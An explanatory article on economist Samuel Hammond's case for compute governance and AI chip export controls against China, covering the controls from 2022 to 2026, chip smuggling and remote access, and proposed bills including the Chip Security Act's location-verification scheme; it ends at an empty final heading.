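# Samuel Hammond on compute governance, chip export controls and US-China AI competition

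## Who is Samuel Hammond, and why does he start from computing power?

Samuel Hammond is an economist who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington. He wants the United States to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China, check where exported chips end up, and closely monitor the few companies that train the most capable models, while loosening the rules on most of the rest of the economy. FAI started its AI programme in April 2023. Hammond was a senior economist there in 2024 and AI Policy Director by August 2026, and has been Super Intelligence Policy Director since November 2026. In 2024 he published "Ninety-five Theses on AI" in his newsletter, *Second Best*. It is a list of mostly one-line claims about where the technology is going and what governments should do about it.

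Hammond thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, is close. In the Theses he predicted that the preceding twelve months of AI progress would be the slowest for the foreseeable future. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, from November 2026, he wrote that the leading models are already super-intelligent "by any commonsense definition" and may soon surpass humans in every cognitive domain. Some of that shift comes from a change in what he means by super-intelligence. In 2024 he mostly meant a single unified system, which he said was not inevitable, but by 2026 he means persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts along several dimensions, which is a lower standard. Under either definition, the short timetable matters for chip policy because the stock of chips that each country holds now could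 count for a lot if AGI is a few years off. If it were thirty years off, withholding a shipment this year would matter little, because the chips would be scrap long before then.

### Why hardware

"Compute" usually means the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centers. Models also need data and algorithms, which are much harder for a government to control.

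Hammond asserts the importance of hardware in his Theses but doesn't argue for it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the argument at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can pass it on for almost nothing and still have it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. A small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government with influence over those companies has influence over who gets the chips.

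That influence matters largely because more compute has so far produced more capable AI. Sastry and colleagues note that the general performance of large language models improves predictably as developers apply more compute.

Hammond concludes in one of the Theses that the most robust forms of AI governance "will involve the infrastructure and hardware layers". This thesis appears under a heading that calls most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature, so he offers hardware as an alternative to a comprehensive AI statute. Elsewhere in the list, he defends compute thresholds, the legal lines above which a developer has duties, by calling training compute "an imperfect but robust proxy for model capability" and praising its simplicity. Compute is also the main limit on AI progress in his forecast. He expected AGI to speed up research and perhaps become superhuman quickly, but thought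 a sudden leap to godlike intelligence unlikely, partly because chips would run short.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for AI capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a given amount of compute yields more capability each year, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of their own proposal. They add that narrow models needing little compute can still be dangerous, and that controls give their targets an incentive to smuggle chips or build their own. Hammond conceded part of this in 2024, when he wrote that AI systems that improve themselves might become dangerously powerful on existing hardware. The case for focusing on hardware is therefore strongest at the frontier at a given moment, because whoever has far more chips can train and run more than a rival with similar methods. Compute is a weaker guide to what a smaller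 stock of chips will be able to do three years later.

### How a chip falls under the controls

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods and technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and keeps the list of controlled items. Anyone who wants to ship a listed item to a restricted destination needs a licence, which BIS can grant, refuse or attach conditions to. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia, for example, needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips to China, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

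For AI chips the main test is a number called total processing performance. It is the number of operations that the chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2023 version of the rule put the line at 4,800. Two Nvidia chips show how it works. The H100 was the company's leading data-center chip when BIS drew that line, and the H20 is a cut-down relative that Nvidia designed for China. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives the H100 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* gives the H20 296 trillion:

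- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H100 scores 3.3 times the threshold and the H20 about half of it. Multiplying by the bit length stops a seller from making a chip look slower by quoting its speed on longer numbers. At 16 bits the H100 does 989 trillion operations a second, but 989 × 16 is 15,824, nearly the same score.

On this measure the H20 has 15% of the H100's performance, which makes it a poor chip for training a large model. During inference, which means running a finished model, a language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each piece. With a single user, the chip spends most of its time waiting for that data, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35, and larger, at 96 gigabytes against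 80.

If a model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them once, which it must do for each piece of text it generates. That caps it at about 48 pieces a second. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds, which caps it at 57, or 19% more. This is close to the figure that the chip analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported when the new designs came out. They found that one of the chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then read the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again.

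So the 4,800 threshold measures a chip's fitness for training much better than its fitness for use. This gap has grown since 2023. The systems Hammond describes in his November 2026 announcement are teams of agents that use inference to work on a problem for weeks.

### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and revised them in October 2023. According to Patel and colleagues, by 9 November 2023 Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two other chips that met the new limits, with mass production due within a month. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and left open what would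 replace it.

The H20 stayed legal until April 2025, when the government blocked its sale to China and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock. The government reversed the block within four months, although the chip's capabilities had not changed. Gordon (2025) recounts in *U.S.-China chip war* that the administration signalled in July that it would license the H20 as part of a trade truce, and that in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their China sales in exchange for licences.

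After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump went much further and said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* explains that this chip has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory. It is therefore at 3.3 times the export-control threshold and lacks the H20's weakness in training. In January 2026 the government began to review H200 applications one by one, subject to security conditions and with a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

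It is unclear how many chips then reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted approvals for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

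By then China was causing much of the delay. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and it had set up its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, dates the first deliveries under them to August. By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law those chips have already arrived. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that covered all 600,000 chips, it would come to $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. Either most of the chips belong to other quarters,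 or Nvidia had not yet booked them as sold, or the count is wrong. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China.

By that date Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. The immediate cause was a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies. Huang left on 12 November after press reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed whom the reports described as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Elon Musk and David Sacks, both technology advisers to Trump, have cast doubt on the spying claim. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diversion, which means moving exported chips to a place or user that the rules forbid. The Commerce and Justice departments say that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and that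 Nvidia stopped selling to the firm in June 2025. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, cites reports that Commerce paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel got in touch, then put off sanctions for months. Jensen Huang had lobbied for months to keep the Chinese market open, and Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported calls from both parties for tighter limits on chip exports.

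Megaspeed's ordinary business showed a second gap in the export controls, separate from smuggling. Remote access means renting the use of chips in another country's data centers instead of importing them. A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could still train a model on rented H100s in Malaysia. The House had already passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to bring such rentals under the export controls, but the administration acted before the Senate did. BIS (2026) announced a new rule on 15 November and stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to act on Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

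The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. At 15,832 units per chip, that is about 758 H100s, less than a tenth of the number of H200s that several Chinese internet companies had each already obtained. The rule adds together data centers that pool their resources over a network, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. Centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

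The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The lawyers say companies may want to contest the threshold and the method of adding up sites, and that some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are also contestable.

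On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that Americans may not supply without a licence. The policy of licensing H200s for China was still in place in early December. Rhodium Group describes one possible future in which that policy is withdrawn and another in which Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big US cloud companies. It thinks a muddled policy somewhere between the two is more likely than either.

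## Why does he want to keep advanced chips from China, and does the evidence support him?

Hammond argues against selling AI chips to China on the premise that the United States has its biggest lead in hardware. In 2024 he mainly wanted more money to enforce existing controls. By 2026 he wanted Congress to write limits on chip sales into law and cut China off from the machines that make chips.

### His case from 2024 to 2026

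In *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security*, his written testimony of May 2024, Hammond (2024) asked a House subcommittee to give BIS the full $223.4 million it had requested for the next fiscal year, an increase of $43 million. His main argument was that a fixed performance limit gets harder to enforce as chips improve. BIS had based its limits on the best chips of about 2022 and 2023. Each new generation is faster, so more of Nvidia's output exceeds those limits. The controls therefore get stricter without anyone rewriting them, because the best chip China can legally buy stays the same while the most advanced chips keep improving. But BIS then has many more chips to watch. Forecasters expected output of the H100 alone to triple that year. If smugglers get 2% of controlled chips, tripling production from one million to three million would raise their take from 20,000 to 60,000 unless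 enforcement improves.

BIS was poorly equipped for this. Hammond cited a House Foreign Affairs Committee report that the bureau had only one in-house Mandarin speaker in 2023 (it later gained a second). At one point only one employee could operate the system for publishing rules in the Federal Register. He wrote that agents relied on what amounted to Google searches and giant spreadsheets, while yearly licence requests had doubled in a decade to 40,000. Above all, he wanted better data systems, so that software could screen licence requests and flag odd patterns in the supply chain. He also asked for a study of remote access, two and a half years before BIS acted on it.

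This evidence shows a weak agency, but a lack of money was not the only obstacle. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who supports tighter controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that additions to the Entity List were heading for their lowest level in a decade. The administration had also shelved a rule covering the subsidiaries of listed companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate, and a bigger staff would not have prevented that.

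In April 2025 Hammond was more worried about the H20, a chip Nvidia could still legally sell to China. TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025) summarises an interview in which he described hardware as America's only structural advantage in AI and said the H20 was eroding it. Nvidia had $16 billion of H20 orders ready for China. The Commerce Department had signalled that it would control the chip, but he thought it was too distracted by President Trump's tariffs to act. He also noted that the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had named hardware as its biggest bottleneck, while China was adding electricity supply quickly, 446 gigawatts in a year by his count. If Chinese labs have plenty of power and few chips, selling them chips relieves their most limiting shortage.

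The government blocked the H20 that month and reversed itself in the summer. By the following spring, Hammond was concentrating on chipmaking equipment. He made the argument in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control Strategy* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) post that Drayson, in *Updates from the AI Team*, credits to him and FAI research fellow Daniel King. China cannot yet build the most advanced chipmaking machines at scale, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. But Chinese factories can still buy some older deep ultraviolet machines, and maintenance for them, from Dutch and Japanese firms whose governments have looser rules than Washington. Many American restrictions also name particular Chinese companies, so a buyer can evade them by ordering through a front company.

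The MATCH Act would ban sales of the key chipmaking tools to anywhere in China. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act to Level the Global Playing Field* (2026), from Sen. Kim's office, lists the main provisions. The bill would also stop foreign firms from supplying or servicing any factory run by one of five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC. Allies would get 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American software, technology or components, as most do. Commerce could delay this by 90 days if talks were going well. Hammond endorsed the bill, saying "That is how you turn a theoretical chokepoint into a real one," in a statement published by Rep. Goodlander's office in *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

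The AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers finished chips, would put the existing ban on selling China the most advanced ones into statute, so that a president could not drop it alone. Sales of other advanced chips would be allowed only if they did not help an adversary's military or leave American buyers short. Castro (2026) explains in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that Congress would get advance notice of sales and could block them by joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the White House wanted.

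In August 2026, Hammond and officials of two conservative groups, American Compass and Heritage Action, signed a letter to the House Republican leaders supporting both bills. The text is in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January and the MATCH Act 36–8 in April. The signatories wanted both added to the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification. They said that a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the defense bill reportedly contained all three, including a stronger MATCH Act.

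Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed a different one. The two chambers still had to agree on a text. The AI OVERWATCH Act was still a proposal when Castro wrote on 12 November.

### What he wants America to win

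Hammond often talks about AI as a race, and in the 2025 interview he called it the one race that America must not lose. He gave a more careful account in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay he wrote with Farrell Gregory, a non-resident fellow at FAI, for American Affairs in the summer of 2026. They argue that Americans score the race by measures such as benchmark results and the time left until AGI, while Chinese policy puts more weight on getting AI into use. China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70% integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it doesn't mention the United States. Chinese cities compete to subsidise AI companies, typically paying 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute for training. Gregory and Hammond still want the United States to compete for leadership, but they think China's advantage in physical production could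 eventually offset America's lead in models.

That complicates the argument for chip controls. Gregory and Hammond attribute China's shortage of compute partly to the controls, and they say the shortage is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on applications. So the controls may have pushed China toward applications, where Gregory and Hammond think it is strongest. But applications need chips too. A factory that uses a model all day needs inference capacity, so a country with few chips can run fewer such factories.

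In the 2024 Theses, Hammond described a different race, in which China played no part. He wrote that two or three American companies were driving the race to build a superintelligence and had a good deal of freedom over what happened next. He thought creating one would be dangerous and destabilising, even if it proved easy to make the system do what its makers intended.

Hammond wants America to win the AI race, but he has also warned about a race to superintelligence. These positions are consistent only if winning means something other than building superintelligence first. In 2024 it could mean something else, because he thought people could use advanced AI to cure diseases and speed up science without ever building a unified superintelligence. On that view, keeping chips from China protects America's lead in useful AI and leaves one fewer country able to build the dangerous kind. But the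 American companies racing to build superintelligence hold much of the compute that the controls protect. The controls slow their foreign rivals without making the companies slow down. Hammond also now uses "superintelligence" more broadly, which makes the two races harder to tell apart.

Others have linked the two aims more directly. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, holds that the United States can pace its own AI development only if China slows down as well. On that view, strict chip controls make caution at home possible. Hammond could use this argument, but his testimony and the August letter defend the controls on grounds of economic and military advantage.

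Talks with Beijing might also reduce the danger. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recounts that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a meeting in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that the two countries would work out best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, found that there were still few details as the next summit approached.

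Chip controls are likely to come up in any such talks. At the 2024 meeting, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. In one possible deal, Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make such a deal harder for a president to offer, because it would write the ban on the most advanced chips into law. Neither the August letter nor the *American Affairs* essay discusses the dialogue.

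Some critics think the race story mainly serves the companies that promote it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned Californians that a state AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and used the rivalry to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. The article also points out that AI Plus doesn't mention AGI and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise its compute. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) objects that the race framework obscures how the two countries' goals differ.

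The point about China's aims applies less to Hammond than to most people who talk about a race, because he and Gregory make much the same point. His employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among its donors on its *About Us* page, where it also says that staff are free to hold their own views. But his position on chips is awkward for some of those donors. Transformer reports that a trade group representing Meta and Microsoft has resisted tighter export controls, and that Nvidia has called the controls misguided.

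The MATCH Act has a clearer commercial backer. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, is a driving force behind the bill. Two of the five Chinese companies named in the bill, CXMT and YMTC, make memory chips, so Micron would benefit if the bill hurt them, whether or not it is good policy.

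### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

Opponents of the controls argue that they strengthen the Chinese industry that Washington wants to hold back. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that chipmakers have very high initial costs, which a larger market spreads over more sales. Each chip that Nvidia sells in China helps pay for its next design and takes a customer from a Chinese rival. A ban cuts that income and gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. ITIF would bar sales to organisations that threaten national security and let other Chinese companies order new American chips after a fixed wait of six or twelve months.

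Chinese industry shows signs of learning fast. In *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), Imran Khalid cites an analysis which found that China's makers of chipmaking equipment had matured to a degree that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier. He adds that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen to produce 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale as early as this year.

Feith replies that Beijing's push for self-reliance is much older than the chip controls. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American restrictions. That is good evidence that China would want its own chip industry even without the controls, but it doesn't show how much a protected market speeds up that industry's growth.

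Beijing's conduct is a bigger problem for the argument about revenue. Castro, who works at ITIF and opposes sweeping new controls, reports that in November 2025 Chinese authorities told state-funded data centers to use domestic chips. The following January they discouraged purchases of the H200, while Washington was moving to allow its sale. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its latest reported quarter, much less than the $16 billion of H20 orders that Hammond wanted to stop in 2025. American controls may be one reason Beijing is now so wary of depending on Nvidia. But if Beijing keeps its companies from buying American chips, lifting the controls won't bring back much of the revenue.

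Huawei would also have to make enough chips to fill the protected market, and so far it can't. Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates for 2026 that put American output at the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% as much. King and Hammond put Huawei's share at under 1%, based on 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips, which looks a little too low. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, 750,000 Ascends are worth 94,000 to 150,000 B300s, or 1.4% to 2.2% of American output. The Institute for Progress has endorsed the MATCH Act, so it isn't neutral. But even if Huawei made five times the institute's upper estimate, it would still make less than an eighth as much as the American companies.

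The limits on equipment are probably a large part of the reason. Feith's clearest example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, where American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from making the most advanced chips at scale. The best answer to the self-reliance objection is that, although a ban on chip sales increases demand for Huawei's products, the ban on equipment limits how many it can supply. That answer is incomplete, because the equipment ban also gives a protected market to Chinese toolmakers, the companies whose progress Khalid describes.

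The MATCH Act also depends on allies who have reason to be annoyed. Washington is asking their companies to give up significant Chinese revenue while American firms may still sell some advanced chips there (CNAS, 2026), and every H200 licence makes that request harder to justify.

China has much better access to compute than its production suggests. The production estimates imply that American companies make between 43 and 111 times as much AI computing power as Huawei, but King and Hammond put the American share of the world's AI compute at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of only five to one. Chinese companies have imported chips, legally and illegally, and rent computing power abroad. Rhodium Group's two scenarios show how much these imports and rentals matter. In one, Chinese firms rent compute through US cloud companies. The other assumes an end to H200 sales and strict enforcement of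 the rules on smuggling and remote access. Both compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute.

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

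The strict policy gives the United States a larger lead for any given rate of growth in Chinese chip production. Critics argue, however, that strict controls make that production grow faster. If they are entirely right, and strict controls bring fast growth while a permissive policy brings slow growth, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. In 2027, though, it is twelvefold under strict controls and sevenfold under the permissive policy. After 2030 the comparison would probably favor the permissive policy, because strict controls would have left China with a fast-growing chip industry of its own.

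This fits Wessner's conclusion in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that better algorithms and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. A lead in compute also doesn't guarantee an equal lead in what the models can do. In May, the Carnegie Endowment expected that Chinese models would soon be about as capable as the American models then causing alarm.

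So the value of the controls depends heavily on what happens in the next few years. Rhodium Group thinks the central question is whether AI systems that build their own successors without human help would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have more gradual effects. If such systems arrive by about 2028 and the advantage is decisive, a 12-fold lead in 2027 could be worth having even if it leads to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If AI spreads more like electricity, as many Chinese policymakers seem to expect, the critics' worry about the 2030s matters more.

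## How would tracking exported chips work, and what are the objections?

Rhodium Group's projection of a twelvefold American lead in 2027 assumes that officials can find smuggled chips and stop the trade, but nobody can currently count them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, and researchers have to rely on press reports, adverts and the few cases that reach court. The median is much smaller than the 879,000 chips that Washington has since approved for China, though few of those had arrived by July.

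Some of the evidence is public. Sellers have advertised Nvidia H100s on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The reports about China's leading labs are more serious and harder to check. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors to China* (2026). In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, which are a generation newer than the H200 and which Nvidia is barred from selling to China. The site said smugglers had installed servers in countries that could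 legally buy them, waited for suppliers to inspect them, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

The letter that Hammond signed in August 2026 cites "recent reporting" that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was also trained on restricted Blackwell chips, "at least partly on Chinese soil". Any training outside China may have used rented chips rather than smuggled ones.

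### What Hammond and his employer have backed

Hammond was interested in tracking chips before Congress had a bill on it. In his 2024 testimony, he wanted the Commerce Department to assess whether on-chip mechanisms could help enforce limits on who uses the chips. The August 2026 letter endorses the Chip Security Act in a single sentence, as a bill "requiring location verification technology for advanced AI chips".

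Hammond's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the fuller case in *The Chip Security Act* (2025). The article argues mainly that smuggling is real and that location checks would be a cheap and workable way to deter it, but also that tracking would make it safer for American companies to export widely. An official who suspects that a Malaysian buyer will pass its chips on to China can currently either refuse the licence or take the risk. If the seller can show each month where the chips are, the official can approve the sale and find out quickly if the suspicion was right. The sponsors made the same argument in the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which raises the prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" to America's partners.

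This fits Hammond's wider position, since he wants China to have fewer chips but has no obvious reason to want the same for Malaysia or Brazil.

### What the Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment covers chips and computers already on the export-control list, but only if their makers design or market them for data centers. Ordinary processors, network switches and chips inside the United States are exempt.

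Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether the chip has gone illegally to China or another country of concern. Several methods would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all the chips
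- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

The letter's description is too strong because, under the June text, Commerce could accept audits and signed statements from some buyers without ever requiring location technology.

The bill has become weaker in other ways too. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days rather than a year, and required licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The committee's March 2026 text kept reporting compulsory, but under the June text the final rule only "may" include it. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

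Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the delay and to the word "periodic". A data center operator who knows when the auditors are coming can bring the missing chips back for the day or borrow some. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants random or short-notice visits like those in nuclear inspections. The text would allow Commerce to insist on such visits but doesn't require it to. The scheme The Information described shows why repeated checks matter, since the servers reportedly passed an inspection before they were sent to China.

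The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates it at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, to pay for the equivalent of ten more employees at BIS. Hammond had asked for an extra $43 million for BIS in one year.

By early December the bill was close to passing as part of the defense package. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only Scott's approval had still been needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's bill.

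### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in Singapore. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, proving which chip answered. The server records how long the exchange took.

No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal has covered at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is at most 750 km away:

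- 5 ms × 300 km/ms ÷ 2 = 750 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip to a chip there would take at least 17.3 milliseconds:

- 2 × 2,600 km ÷ 300 km/ms = 17.3 ms

The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen. A smuggler there could delay a reply, which would make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it reach Singapore sooner. A relay computer in Singapore wouldn't help, because it would still have to wait for the chip's signature from Shenzhen.

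A slow reply proves much less about the chip's location. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so it might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Singapore on a busy network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, because one quick reply is enough to show that the chip was nearby at that moment.

With more servers, the method can also estimate a chip's position. According to the Foundation, systems that use a dozen or more servers have a median error of about 60 miles (97 km), which it considers enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That claim is reasonable for Singapore, but less so for places near China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, and half of all estimates would be off by more than about 97 km.

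The method also depends on the secret key staying on the chip. If someone extracts it, a computer in Singapore can sign the replies while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The Foundation concedes that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips.

Timing also cannot reveal who is using a chip or for what purpose. The chips in Southeast Asia that Megaspeed rented to Chinese companies would have passed every location check. A whistleblower could help more in such cases. The Foundation also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the fines collected.

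The owner of a smuggled chip can also evade tracking by disconnecting it from the internet. The chip keeps working normally, and the server detects only that it has stopped responding. Tracking would therefore give investigators a list of missing chips and their last known buyers, which is much more than they have now. But they would get this information only if someone reported it, so the change from compulsory to optional reporting could matter more than the choice of technology.

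### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's strongest public objection is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building a backdoor into a chip, or a kill switch that could disable it remotely, would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

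The Foundation replies that the Act doesn't require kill switches, GPS tracking or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). That is correct, but the June text doesn't ban them either. It provides that nothing in the section should be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. The suspicion also had some basis in the original bill, which required Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Huizenga's text drops that study.

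A location check is much less intrusive than a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a number and needn't accept any outside command. Faulty code could still give attackers a way in. Some secure data centers keep their machines off the internet, so audits would suit them better, which is a good reason to allow several methods. The June text requires Commerce to examine whether later improvements would introduce new vulnerabilities.

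### Would it work on a million chips?

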